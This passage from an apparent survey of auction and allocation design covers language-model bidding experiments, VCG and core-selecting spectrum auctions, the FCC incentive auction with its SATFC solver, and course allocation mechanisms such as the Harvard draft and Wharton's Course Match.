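In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) ran similar auctions with four older language models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. Three copies of a model competed for a prize worth up to $49. In sealed second-price auctions, the models bid $2.67 too little on average, whereas people usually bid too much. The models' short written plans often described a strategy suited to auctions where winners pay their own bid. When the price rose gradually and bidders could not see others drop out, the average shortfall was about $0.50. A short reminder that the bid decides whether you win, not what you pay, reduced the average error in sealed bids from $3.20 to $1.95. Describing the auction as a menu, in which the other bids set the price of winning, had no detectable effect. More capable models already bid close to their values,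 so these changes could improve their bids only slightly.

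## Spectrum auctions in the field

Governments have auctioned radio spectrum for more than thirty years, and these sales are the largest test of package allocation in practice. A regulator offers many licences at once, each for a block of frequencies in one area. *Beyond Revenue and Welfare* (2025) notes that licences for neighbouring areas or adjacent blocks may be worth far more together. Other licences are substitutes, such as those for two blocks in the same city. The bidders are companies that can hire experts, yet almost no government uses VCG to sell spectrum.

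### What goes wrong with VCG prices

Ausubel and Milgrom's main objection to VCG is that revenue can be zero even when competition is strong. Suppose two licences are for sale. Bidder 1 wants both and values the pair at 10, while bidders 2 and 3 each want a single licence and value it at 10. VCG gives one licence to each of bidders 2 and 3. The other bidders' total value is 10 whether or not bidder 2 takes part, so bidder 2 pays nothing, and the same holds for bidder 3. The government receives nothing, although bidder 1 offered 10 for the pair and all three bidders would have been willing to pay 10 if the licences had been sold as a single lot.

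More competition can also lower revenue. Without bidder 3, the government would collect 10. Losing bidders can exploit this by raising their bids together. If bidders 2 and 3 each valued a licence at only 2.5, bidder 1 should win, but bidders 2 and 3 could get the licences for free by both bidding 10. A single company could do the same by entering under two names. The prices also discourage useful mergers. Bidders 2 and 3 would have to pay 10 after merging, so they would merge only if that created more than 10 in extra value.

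None of these defects occurs if bidder 1 would also pay 5 for a single licence. Each winner then pays 5 and the government collects 10. Ausubel and Milgrom prove that the defects never occur when every bidder has a gross substitutes valuation. But one bidder outside that class is enough to cause all of them, for some valuations of the other bidders.

Complexity is another obstacle, and bidders have to trust the seller to compute the prices correctly and keep their reports secret from rivals. But complexity can't be the whole explanation, because Chile has used other kinds of package auction to buy school milk, and London has used them to buy bus services.

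Economists often describe the revenue problem in terms of the core. An outcome is in the core if no group made up of the seller and some bidders could do better by trading among themselves. In the example, the seller and bidder 1 both get nothing, although they could share 10. Bikhchandani and Ostroy proved that the VCG outcome is in the core exactly when removing any group of bidders lowers welfare by at least the sum of the losses from removing each of them alone (cited in Maniyar, 2026, *Fair Combinatorial Auctions*). Here, removing either bidder 2 or bidder 3 lowers welfare by 10, but so does removing both, so the condition fails.

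Even a core outcome can leave the seller with nothing. If three identical licences are for sale and only two buyers want one each, at values of 10 and 8, both pay zero under VCG, and no group could do better by trading among themselves. Maniyar proves that when the condition holds, the core contains a single most equal division, which here gives 6 each to the seller and the two buyers. A strategy-proof rule can't generally reach it, because Holmström's theorem ties efficient strategy-proof auctions to VCG prices.

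### Rising prices for single licences

The US Federal Communications Commission has used the simultaneous ascending auction to sell spectrum since 1994. Paul Milgrom, Robert Wilson and Preston McAfee proposed it, and other countries have used it in dozens of sales. Companies bid on individual licences in rounds, and each new bid must exceed the standing high bid by a minimum amount. All the licences stay open for bidding until a round passes without a new bid on any of them. If every bidder has a gross substitutes valuation and always bids for its best package at current prices, the final allocation is efficient, up to the size of the bid increments.

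When licences are complements, bidders face the exposure problem. Suppose a company values two licences at 10 together but at nothing separately, and holds the high bid of 4 on each. A rival then bids 7 for the second. If the company stops, it pays 4 for a licence it can't use. If it outbids the rival, it pays more than 11 for a pair worth 10. A company that foresees this may bid too cautiously and lose licences it values more than its rivals do.

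Auctions with rising item prices can lose much of the possible welfare even if bidders honestly name their favourite package at every price. Blumrosen and Nisan proved in *Informational Limitations of Ascending Combinatorial Auctions* that no such auction can guarantee more than a 4/√m share of the best welfare for m items. With 1,600 licences, that is at most a tenth. The bound holds even with unlimited computing, different prices for different bidders, and a final allocation that uses every answer given during the auction.

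Because prices never fall, an ascending auction may not reveal which allocation is best. Suppose Bob values licence A at 20, licence B at 20 and the pair also at 20. Alice values the pair at 20 and each licence alone at some amount below 10. The best allocation gives Alice whichever single licence she values more and gives Bob the other. Alice will ask for A alone only when B costs more than 10 and A less than 10, and for B alone only when A costs more than 10 and B less than 10. Once the price of B passes 10, she will therefore never ask for B alone. The seller can learn something about her value for at most one of the single licences, so it can't tell which she values more.

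Blumrosen and Nisan proved a bound of the same size for rising package prices that are the same for all bidders. Rising prices that differ by both package and bidder can reach the optimum, but the seller may need a huge number of them. These are worst-case results for unrestricted valuations, so a real sale may lose much less.

### The combinatorial clock auction

Ausubel, Cramton and Milgrom designed the combinatorial clock auction to remove the exposure problem. According to *Spectrum Auction Design*, a tutorial, it has two bidding phases followed by a calculation:

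1. In the clock phase, the regulator raises the prices of individual licences, and bidders name the package they want at current prices.
2. In a supplementary round, bidders can submit further bids on other packages.
3. The regulator finds the combination of non-overlapping bids with the highest total and calculates what the winners pay.

A company that bids 10 for a pair wins both licences or neither. The payments are usually core-selecting, meaning the winners together pay enough that the losers' bids offer the seller no better deal. Among the payments with the lowest such total, a common version picks those closest to VCG prices. In the earlier example, VCG prices are zero and bidder 1 offers 10, so bidders 2 and 3 pay 5 each.

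This rule is not strategy-proof. If bidder 2 reports 6 instead of 10, bidder 3's VCG price rises to 4 and bidder 2's stays at 0. The two winners must still pay 10 in total, so each pays 3 more than its VCG price, and bidder 2 pays 3 instead of 5. Bidder 2 pays half of whatever it reports, as long as bidder 3 reports 10. But if both report 4, their total is less than bidder 1's offer, so bidder 1 wins and welfare drops from 20 to 10.

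Designers can reduce this incentive but not remove it. *Incentives in Core-Selecting Auctions* shows that the incentive to misreport is smallest when the rule picks a core outcome for which no other core outcome is better for some bidders and worse for none. The lowest-revenue core outcome meets this test. The paper also shows that if the rule picks that outcome, revenue never falls when a bid rises, unlike under VCG. However, the core in these results is defined by reported values. *Impossibility of core-selecting auctions* (2016) proves that any auction whose equilibrium outcome is efficient and in the core for the true values must give everyone the same profits as VCG, so no such auction exists when the VCG outcome lies outside the core.

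*Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions* (2025) lists Portugal, Switzerland and the United Kingdom among the countries that have sold spectrum with core-selecting payments, and puts the revenue at many billions of dollars. There is much less evidence on whether the licences went to the companies that valued them most. Regulators have seldom published the bids, though Canada has for sales of regional licences. Published bids can confirm only that payments were in the core for those bids, which the rule guarantees anyway. PolicyTracker's *Incentive auctions absence is as notable as presence* reports that the format has become less popular.

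### Buying back television channels

In 2012 Congress authorised the FCC to buy broadcasting rights from television stations and sell the frequencies to mobile companies. Bidding in this "incentive auction" ran from March 2016 to March 2017. Phone networks need the same frequencies over wide areas, so a few stations could have blocked the plan.

Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and Segal (2017), who advised the FCC on the design, use three stations in a line to explain the problem in *Economics and computer science of a radio spectrum reallocation*. Station N in the north and station S in the south use channel 4, and station C between them uses channel 3. Suppose a phone company values channel 4 at 10, and N and S are worth 3 each to their owners. Each owner knows that the deal fails without their station and can hold out for up to 7, so together they might demand 14.

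Congress weakened this position by guaranteeing stations their coverage but not their channel. The FCC could move any station that didn't sell, a process known as repacking, and set aside money for moving costs. N and S now have to compete with C, because if they ask for too much, the FCC can buy C instead and move N and S to channel 3, where they are too far apart to interfere with each other.

VCG was unworkable here, partly because it tends to pay sellers more than buyers contribute, and the FCC needed to cover its costs. The researchers also could not find the exact best allocation at national scale, even with weeks on large computer clusters. VCG needs a further calculation for every winner, and with the approximations they could compute, a station's price could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. Owners could not have checked the result either, because the law kept bids confidential.

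The FCC used falling prices instead. Newman, Leyton-Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Incentive Auction Design Alternatives*, describe the rules:

1. Each station's price was a base price multiplied by the station's score. The base price started at $900 and the highest score was 1 million, so the highest opening offer was $900 million.
2. In each round, the base price fell by 5% or by $9, whichever was more.
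3. The FCC went through the stations one at a time and checked whether each could still have a channel alongside the stations that had already refused to sell. If not, its price froze.
4. If there was room, the FCC looked at the owner's answer. An owner who accepted the lower price stayed in the auction. One who refused left for good and kept broadcasting without payment.

When every station had either left or frozen, the frozen ones sold at their last price.

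A station's score was the square root of the product of the number of viewers it reached and the number of stations it could interfere with. This kept offers high for stations that would be hard to fit in, which can reduce both the FCC's payments and the value of the stations it removes. Suppose N, S and C are worth 4, 3 and 6 million dollars, and only one channel is available, which N and S can share but C cannot share with either. If all three get the same price, C refuses first, when the price falls to 6. N and S no longer fit, so the FCC pays 6 for each and removes stations worth 7 in total. If C has twice the score of the others, N refuses first, when its price reaches 4 and C's is 8. C no longer fits, so its price freezes at 8, and S later refuses too and shares the channel with N. The FCC pays 8 instead of 12 and removes only C, which is worth 6.

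For an owner with one station, the falling-price auction was a clock auction of the kind Li proved obviously strategy-proof (OSP). The owner's best plan was to accept every offer above the station's value and refuse the first one below it. A frozen price didn't change this, because the owner then received the last offer they had accepted.

In the actual auction, owners in the main UHF band could also take a smaller payment and move to a channel in the less desirable VHF band. Newman and colleagues point out that this removed the obviously dominant strategy. VHF had limited room, and only 52% of bids to move to its lower part and 13% of bids to move to its upper part succeeded, so some owners may have gained by asking for a VHF channel early. However, in simulations with straightforward bidding, an auction without the VHF option cost 23% to 32% more.

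### A colouring problem every few seconds

Checking whether a set of stations fits into the remaining channels is an NP-complete version of graph colouring, in which linked points must get different colours. The points are stations, the colours are channels and the links join stations that would interfere with each other. The network covered 2,993 stations in the United States and Canada, with about 2.7 million rules of the form "A can't use this channel if B uses that one". The FCC had simplified the problem by ignoring interference from any single station that affected at most 0.5% of another's audience.

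Leyton-Brown and colleagues translated each check into a satisfiability problem and tried existing solvers. The best solved about 80% of cases within a minute, the longest the FCC could allow. Since every check in the auction would draw on the same set of stations and rules, they then used an automated search to tune their own program on over a million cases from simulated auctions. The result, SATFC, ran eight solvers in parallel and solved more than 96% of cases within a minute.

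When SATFC ran out of time checking whether a station fit, the FCC assumed that it didn't and froze its price. If the station did fit, the FCC could pay too much, but the owner's best strategy stayed the same and the final channel plan still worked. An approximate version of VCG would not have had this protection. SATFC was also quicker at finding a channel than at proving there was none, so most timeouts involved stations that didn't fit.

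### What the auction achieved

The FCC first tried to clear 21 channels, or 126 MHz. Buying out the stations would have cost $86.4 billion, while mobile companies offered only $23.5 billion for the frequencies. The FCC therefore lowered its target and repeated both auctions. Revenue covered the costs in the fourth stage, when the target was 14 channels (84 MHz). The FCC's *Incentive Auction Closing and Channel Reassignment Public Notice* (2017) gives the totals.

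| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Winning bids for 2,776 mobile licences | $19.77 billion |
| The same after discounts for rural providers and small businesses | $19.32 billion |
| Payments to television stations | $10.05 billion |
| Set aside for moving costs | up to $1.75 billion |
| Left to reduce the federal deficit | at least $7.31 billion |

Gary Epstein, an FCC official, said there were 175 winning stations, 145 of which agreed to go off the air without a VHF channel. In another 2017 notice, the FCC counted 987 stations that had to change channels.

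Ausubel, Aperjis and Baranov (2017), in *Market Design and the FCC Incentive Auction*, argue that the reallocation clearly raised welfare, because the frequencies were worth at least $19.3 billion to the mobile companies, while the stations' owners valued what they gave up at no more than about $10 billion. They too worked on the auction, but their inference assumes only that nobody traded at a loss. It leaves out viewers, who weren't bidding, and about 13% of American households with a television relied on broadcasts alone.

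Whether the FCC bought the right stations is harder to judge. Leyton-Brown and colleagues could compute the exact optimum in simulations only for stations near New York. In those simulations, the falling-price auction removed stations worth 0.8% to 10% more than necessary, and paid 14% to 30% less than VCG would have. No such comparison exists for the whole country. Newman and colleagues instead simulated national auctions with parts of the design changed, using two models of what stations were worth. The ranges in the table cover the average results under both models.

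| Change to the design | Payments to stations | Value of stations removed |
|---|---|---|
| Best off-the-shelf solver instead of SATFC | +22% to +45% | +22% to +45% |
| Four stages instead of starting at the right target | +19% to +50% | +14% to +26% |
| Same opening price for every station | −12% to about +50% | −6% to +25% |

The comparison in the last row depends heavily on the assumed values. The FCC's scores do better under a model from earlier research, while equal prices do better under a model that Newman and colleagues built from the actual bids. The bid-based model predicted that 60% of UHF stations would take part, close to the true 64%, whereas the earlier model predicted that nearly all of them would.

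The stages were expensive in both models. An owner who refuses an offer in an early stage keeps a channel for good, which can disrupt the plan for a later stage. Newman and colleagues suggest selling the mobile licences first at each target and stopping the purchases once their cost passes that revenue. In the first stage, the cost of the frozen stations passed $50 billion in the opening round, so the FCC could have stopped then instead of continuing for a month. In simulations without VHF, this rule came within about 1% of an auction that started with the right target.

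### Owners of several stations

The argument for honest bidding fails for a company with more than one station, because withholding one may raise the price of another. Suppose four stations in a city are worth 2, 5, 6 and 10, all have the same score, and only two can stay on the air. With honest bidding, the station worth 10 leaves the auction first, then the one worth 6, and the other two sell at 6 each. If one company owns the two that sell, it gains 4 + 1 = 5. But if it keeps the station worth 5 out of the auction, that station takes one of the two places. The station worth 10 takes the other, and those worth 2 and 6 sell at 10 each. The company gains 8 on the one station it sells. The FCC pays 20 instead of 12, and the city loses stations worth 8 instead of 7.

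Newman and colleagues report that Doraszelski, Seim, Sinkinson and Wang studied such strategies in regional simulations with up to 8% of UHF stations. The four concluded that the FCC could have limited the damage by restricting which of its stations an owner could enter. The simulations estimate what owners could have gained, not how many of them tried it.

### The one place the FCC used VCG

The sale of mobile licences began with a rising clock, which determined how many interchangeable blocks each company won in each area. An assignment stage, which the FCC ran by VCG, then decided who got which frequencies. Maniyar reports that in the area covering DeKalb, Illinois, and Kenosha, Wisconsin, T-Mobile bid $3.5 million in the assignment stage for the three blocks it received and U.S. Cellular bid $8.7 million for its three. Both paid nothing in that stage. Dish Network had bid about $237,000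 for a block that went to U.S. Cellular, but either large company's bids alone were enough to keep Dish from getting it, so neither made Dish worse off by taking part.

According to Maniyar, Ausubel and Baranov found three such areas. *Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions* notes that core-selecting payments could have avoided some of the zero prices, though they would have caused difficulties in other stages. The sums were small, and in DeKalb and Kenosha payments of about $237,000 would have been enough to rule out a side deal with Dish.

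### Recent sales and proposals

In June 2026 the FCC closed its first spectrum auction in four years, after a lapse in its legal authority. Bids for the 200 licences totalled more than $3.5 billion. Seventeen bidders competed over 72 rounds, according to Broadband Communities' *First FCC Spectrum Auction in 4 Years Yields $3.5 Billion* (2026), and up to $3.3 billion goes to federal programmes, including the replacement of insecure network equipment. The FCC judged the sale by its prices, its proceeds and the return of idle frequencies to use. R Street Institute's *The Airwaves Are Going on Sale Again* argues instead that the FCC should design its planned sale of another 160 MHz for efficiency and not mainly for revenue.

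Ausubel and colleagues favour clock auctions with interchangeable blocks over the older simultaneous ascending format because they think clock auctions finish sooner, let bidders switch between blocks more easily and leave less room for manipulation. *A Computational and Experimental Examination of the FCC Incentive Auction*, a thesis, compared the two formats in simulations and laboratory experiments. The clock auction took fewer rounds in the simulations, but it was less efficient and raised less revenue in both settings. It could also leave bidders committed to spending more than their budgets.

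Incentive auctions have not spread beyond the United States, where the FCC used one again for the 39 GHz band. A 2025 proposal, *Dual Track Auction for Market Based Determination of Spectrum Clearing*, would replace the costly stages with two clock auctions, one for each of two amounts of spectrum that could be cleared. One auction gets a head start, and after that the regulator always runs the next round of whichever auction has the lower surplus of revenue over costs. When both have finished, the option with the higher surplus wins if that surplus is positive. American law requires revenue of at least 110% of clearing costs.

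### Values that nobody sees

A regulator, unlike an experimenter, sees only bids, so researchers have to infer bidders' values from them, as Bajari and Fox (2005) did for an early American sale in *Measuring the Efficiency of an FCC Spectrum Auction*. *Beyond Revenue and Welfare* estimates values in Canada's 2023 auction of 3800 MHz licences from the bids in each round, assuming that companies always bid for their best package at current prices. If they held back or bluffed, the estimates are wrong, and so is any conclusion about how another format would have performed.

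Companies sometimes bid for reasons other than winning licences. In a 2008 auction, the FCC promised to attach "open access" conditions to one block of frequencies if bids for it reached $4.64 billion. Google, which apparently wanted the conditions, bid until the total passed that amount, then stopped and won no licences.

Knowing the bidders' values exactly wouldn't be enough to determine the best allocation, because a phone company may value a licence partly for keeping a competitor out, which harms customers. Regulators therefore accept lower revenue, and sometimes an allocation worth less in total to the bidders, to get more competitors. In the incentive auction, discounts for rural providers and small businesses came to $450 million.

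## Course allocation in the field

Universities rarely sell seats in popular courses, so they must allocate them without the payments that VCG depends on. Students still care about which courses they get together, because courses can clash, overlap or build on one another.

### Why strategy-proof rules become dictatorships

Suppose Finance and Negotiation have one seat each, and Alice and Ben both want both courses. The simplest strategy-proof rule lets Alice choose first and Ben choose from what is left, so Alice takes both seats and Ben gets nothing. Like Li's prize game, this is in effect a posted-price sale in which every price is zero. The outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other allocation would be better for one student without being worse for the other.

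A fairer rule would let each student take one course. Students still do best by choosing honestly, but seats can go to waste. If Alice takes Finance and Ben has no use for Negotiation, the Negotiation seat stays empty even if Alice wants it. The school could offer her any seat Ben turns down, but then she may gain by misreporting her preferences. Suppose Alice slightly prefers Negotiation and Ben wants only Finance. If she picks Negotiation first, Ben takes Finance, but if she picks Finance first, Ben turns down Negotiation and she gets both.

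Several theorems show how general this problem is. They appear in Pápai's *Strategyproof and Nonbossy Multiple Assignments* (2001), Ehlers and Klaus's *Coalitional strategy-proof and resource-monotonic solutions for multiple assignment problems* (2003), and Hatfield's *Strategy-proof, efficient, and nonbossy quota allocations* (2009). The theorems use two further conditions. A rule is non-bossy if students can't change anyone else's schedule without changing their own, and neutral if the names of the courses don't matter. The table is based on the published abstracts and on the comparison in Hosseini and Larson's *Multiple Assignment Problems under Lexicographic Preferences* (2019).

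| Theorem | Preferences | Conditions besides strategy-proofness | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pápai | Any strict ranking of schedules | Non-bossy, and every allocation can occur | Sequential dictatorships |
| Ehlers and Klaus | A ranking of single courses carries over to schedules | Pareto efficient, and no group gains by lying together | Sequential dictatorships |
| Hatfield | As above, with the same number of courses for everyone | Pareto efficient, non-bossy and neutral | Serial dictatorships |

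A serial dictatorship fixes the order of choice in advance, while in a sequential dictatorship the next student to choose may depend on what earlier students took.

Giving up efficiency doesn't help much. Babaioff and Manaker Morag (2024), in *On Truthful Mechanisms without Pareto-efficiency*, proved that even without it, strategy-proof, non-bossy and neutral rules must be serial-quota rules, where each person in turn picks a fixed number of items. The quotas can't depend on preferences. Suppose five people share 1,000 items and the last to choose values only five of them. The others might take all five unless each can pick only one item. But those quotas leave the last person with 996 items, which is very unfair if all the items are equally valuable.

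Some bossy rules fall outside these theorems, but they aren't necessarily attractive. One of Babaioff and Manaker Morag's examples allocates everyone's courses according to the first student's preferences. Drawing the order at random gives students equal chances, but Hosseini and Larson cite a proof that no random rule can be strategy-proof, treat identical students identically and be efficient when judged by students' chances before the draw.

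### The Harvard draft

Harvard Business School introduced a manipulable alternative in the mid-1990s. About 900 second-year students submit ranked lists of courses, and a computer allocates roughly 9,000 seats, giving each student one course per round. The order of students is random in the first round and reverses in each later round. Budish and Cantillon (2010), in *The Multi-unit Assignment Problem*, studied the 2005–2006 allocation using the submitted lists and an earlier survey of the same students' preferences.

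Students gain by moving popular courses up their lists and unpopular ones down, as Alice did when she picked Finance first. In a 2011 web appendix, Budish and Cantillon prove that moving an unpopular course down the list has little downside. It either leaves the student's schedule unchanged or replaces a course further down with one of the courses that moved up.

Budish and Cantillon assume the survey answers are honest, which they can't check directly. The differences between the survey and the submitted lists are more consistent with strategic behaviour than with students learning more about the courses, and 82% of students submitted lists consistent with a best response to the other students' lists. A computer search found mutually beneficial trades that would have involved 84% of students and 15% of seats, so the actual allocation was far from Pareto efficient.

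The researchers then simulated two alternatives: the same draft with honest lists, and a serial dictatorship in random order. An average rank of 5.5 would mean that all students got their ten favourite courses.

| Rule | Students who get their favourite course | Average rank of the ten courses |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, honest lists | 83% | 7.76 |
| Draft, strategic lists | 60% | 8.35 |
| Random serial dictatorship | 47% | 8.94 |

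Misreporting therefore harmed students, but replacing the draft with the strategy-proof dictatorship would have harmed them more. Budish and Cantillon attribute this to the "callousness" of students who, under the dictatorship, choose early and take courses they value little but others value highly. Suppose Finance and Negotiation have one seat each. Alice values Finance at 10 and Negotiation at 2, and Ben has the opposite values. Under the dictatorship, whoever goes first takes both courses, so each student has an even chance of 12 or nothing, an average of 6. In the draft, each gets their favourite course, worth 10. The dictatorship's outcome is efficient once the order is known, since the student who went first would lose by giving up either course. Before the draw, however, both students prefer the draft, even if they don't mind risk.

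The students only ranked courses, so an overall comparison of the draft and the dictatorship depends on assumptions about how much each rank is worth. The draft did better whether the favourite course or the average rank was assumed to matter most. In the published version (2012), Budish and Cantillon also design a new draft that reduces the losses from strategic behaviour.

### Nearly equal budgets

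Eric Budish proposed another compromise in 2011, the approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes (A-CEEI). Each student receives a budget of artificial money with no value outside the allocation. Students report their preferences, a computer looks for course prices that balance supply and demand, and each student gets the best schedule they can afford.

Exactly equal budgets can make this impossible. If Alice and Ben have the same preferences and 100 tokens each, they always buy the same schedule, so no prices can divide the two seats between them. If a random draw gives Alice 101 tokens and Ben 100, prices of 101 for Finance and 100 for Negotiation give each of them one course, and neither can afford both.

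Nearly equal budgets also limit envy. If budgets are scaled to lie between 1 and 1 + β, and Ben prefers Alice's schedule to his own, her schedule must cost more than his budget, which is at least 1. If it contains at most k courses, at least one of them costs more than 1/k. When β is below 1/k, Ben could afford the schedule without that course, and he chose something at least as good, so removing one course is enough to end his envy. Serial dictatorship, the extreme case of this mechanism in which budgets differ enormously, has no such limit.

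Even with unequal budgets, perfect prices may not exist. Budish, Cachon and colleagues (2017), in *Course Match*, define the error zⱼ of a course as the number of students who want it minus its number of seats. Empty seats in free courses don't count. Budish proved that some prices always keep the total error within

√(Σⱼ zⱼ²) ≤ √(kM/2),

where M is the number of courses. With 300 courses and at most eight per student, the squared errors add up to at most 1,200, which allows two surplus students in every course. The limit doesn't grow with the number of seats, so it becomes less important as classes get larger.

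These prices depend on students' reports, unlike posted prices, so the mechanism isn't exactly strategy-proof. It is "strategy-proof in the large" because one student's influence on prices shrinks as the number of students grows. However, the formal guarantee applies only when there are many more students than possible rankings of schedules. With 50 courses and five per student, there are about 2.1 million schedules, and the number of ways to rank them far exceeds the number of students at any university.

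### Finding the prices at Wharton

Budish gave up exact strategy-proofness to get a fairer allocation, and computation then became the main constraint. His proof shows that suitable prices exist but not how to find them. Othman, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein proved in *The Complexity of Fairness through Equilibrium* (2013) that finding them is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems whose solutions always exist and can be found by following a path, though the path may be extremely long. An efficient method for finding the prices would also give one for finding Nash equilibria, which most computer scientists believe does not exist. The problem remains hard even if the computer can instantly work out what each student would buy.

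These are worst-case results, and the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania began using the mechanism in 2013 for about 1,700 business students and up to 350 courses. Its software, Course Match, has three stages:

1. It tries many lists of prices, usually raising the prices of courses with too many students and lowering those of courses with too few.
2. It raises prices further until no course exceeds its absolute limit.
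3. It offers each student in turn a 10% larger budget, which they can spend only on courses that still have empty seats.

In spring 2014 the first stage ran on seven servers for 48 hours, tried two million price lists and calculated 4.5 billion times which schedule a student would buy. The theoretical limit on the squared error was 1,404, and the servers' best results averaged about 103. After all three stages, empty seats in courses with a positive price made up only 0.07% of the total value of seats.

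In the previous system, students bid artificial money in an auction and had to guess prices. Those who bid too little for a course they expected to be cheap could lose it, and those who bid too much wasted some of their budget. Budish, Cachon and colleagues compared the two systems.

| Measure | Auction | Course Match |
|---|---|---|
| Second-year students with none of the 20 most expensive courses, fall | 32% | 13% |
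| Second-year students with three or more of them, fall | 5% | 0% |
| Inequality in the total price of second-year schedules, fall (Gini index) | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Students satisfied with their schedule | 45% | 64% |
| Students who considered the system fair | 28% | 65% |

The last two rows count students who gave one of the top two scores on a seven-point scale. These rows compare different years without a control group, and several of the researchers had designed the new system. The improvement in the distribution of expensive courses is better evidence that the new system was fairer, although the 20 most expensive courses may differ between the two systems because prices changed.

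### A faster search, and tests for profitable lies

*Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)* (Budish, Gao and colleagues, 2023) presents a much faster search. The new program also moves prices up and down with demand, but in each round it looks for tiny changes in students' budgets that remove the most remaining error. In one test it found prices with no error in under a minute, while the older commercial software still had errors after four hours. It found error-free prices for every real case tested, the largest in less than an hour on a laptop, so the second and third stages are no longer necessary.

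The budget changes depend on what students report, which gives students new reasons to lie. Suppose Alice and Bob both want the last seat in a computer science course. Alice wants a research project even more, and it is free because it has unlimited places. Bob's second choice is a cheap economics course that is already full, so if he missed the computer science seat, he would overfill economics. The program avoids this by giving Bob the larger budget, and Alice gets only the project.

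The first version of the program had a safeguard that prevented students from envying anyone below them in the initial random order. Alice prefers her project to Bob's seat, so she doesn't envy him and the safeguard doesn't help her. If she falsely ranks the project below computer science, she appears to envy him, and the program must give her the seat whenever she is ahead of him in the order. She still gets the project because it is free. The researchers therefore changed the safeguard to compare each student's schedule with the other student's courses plus any free ones, which gives Alice the same protection if she reports honestly.

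To test for such lies, a computer adjusted one student's reported course values step by step and reran the allocation. The table below shows the number of lies that produced a statistically significant gain for a student who knows everyone else's report but not the random draw.

| School | No safeguard | First safeguard | Revised safeguard | Harvard draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small business school, about 150 students | 1 | 0 | 1 | 66 |
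| Ivy League business school, about 500 students | 21 | 15 | 1 | 107 |
| Another business school, about 500 students | 0 | 0 | 0 | 87 |

The lies against the draft raised the liar's utility by 8% to 26% on average, while the two that worked against the revised safeguard raised it by less than 0.1%. This is better evidence for the mechanism than the large-market theorem, because it uses real reports from schools of realistic size. But the search considered only simple lies and judged each step with only five simulated runs, so it may have missed some that work. The older software was too slow to test, and the researchers suspect that similar lies would work against it.

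Cognomos, which sells schools a version of the new program, supplied the data for these tests. Budish and Othman are founding directors of the company.

### Can students report what they want?

Even an exactly strategy-proof rule works poorly for students who can't describe their preferences. Wharton students can't rank millions of schedules, so they rate each course from 0 to 100 and can add or subtract up to 200 points for any pair. For example, they might add points for taking venture capital and entrepreneurship together, or subtract points if they want only one of the two. The website then lists the schedules that rank highest under these ratings and adjustments, so students can correct them if the order looks wrong. Students can't directly score groups of three or more courses.

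Before Wharton adopted the system, Budish and Kessler tested this way of reporting in an experiment (*Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?*, 2022). Their subjects' reports were accurate enough for the mechanism to reduce envy, but mistakes in the reports did meaningful harm. Participants found it harder to state how much they preferred one course to another than which one they preferred.

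*Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* (2022) addresses students' mistakes in reporting their preferences by using neural networks to model each student's preferences more accurately. Budish, Gao and colleagues say that computing the equilibrium is a major bottleneck for this approach, and they leave open whether their faster program can remove it.

Some courses also give priority to certain students, which equal budgets ignore. *Course Allocation with Credits via Stable Matching* (2025) argues that the allocation should then be stable, meaning roughly that no student and course would both prefer each other to what they have.

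Bissias, Cousins and colleagues (2025) report in *Deploying Fair and Efficient Course Allocation Mechanisms* that the University of Massachusetts Amherst still allocates courses by serial dictatorship. They surveyed more than 1,000 of its students and used the answers to generate artificial students. Using the university's fall 2024 computer science timetable, they compared serial dictatorship with three alternatives, including one in which students take turns choosing one course at a time. As far as they know, their survey is the largest public collection of student preferences. Because it is public, other researchers can use it to test allocation rules without relying on a company's data.
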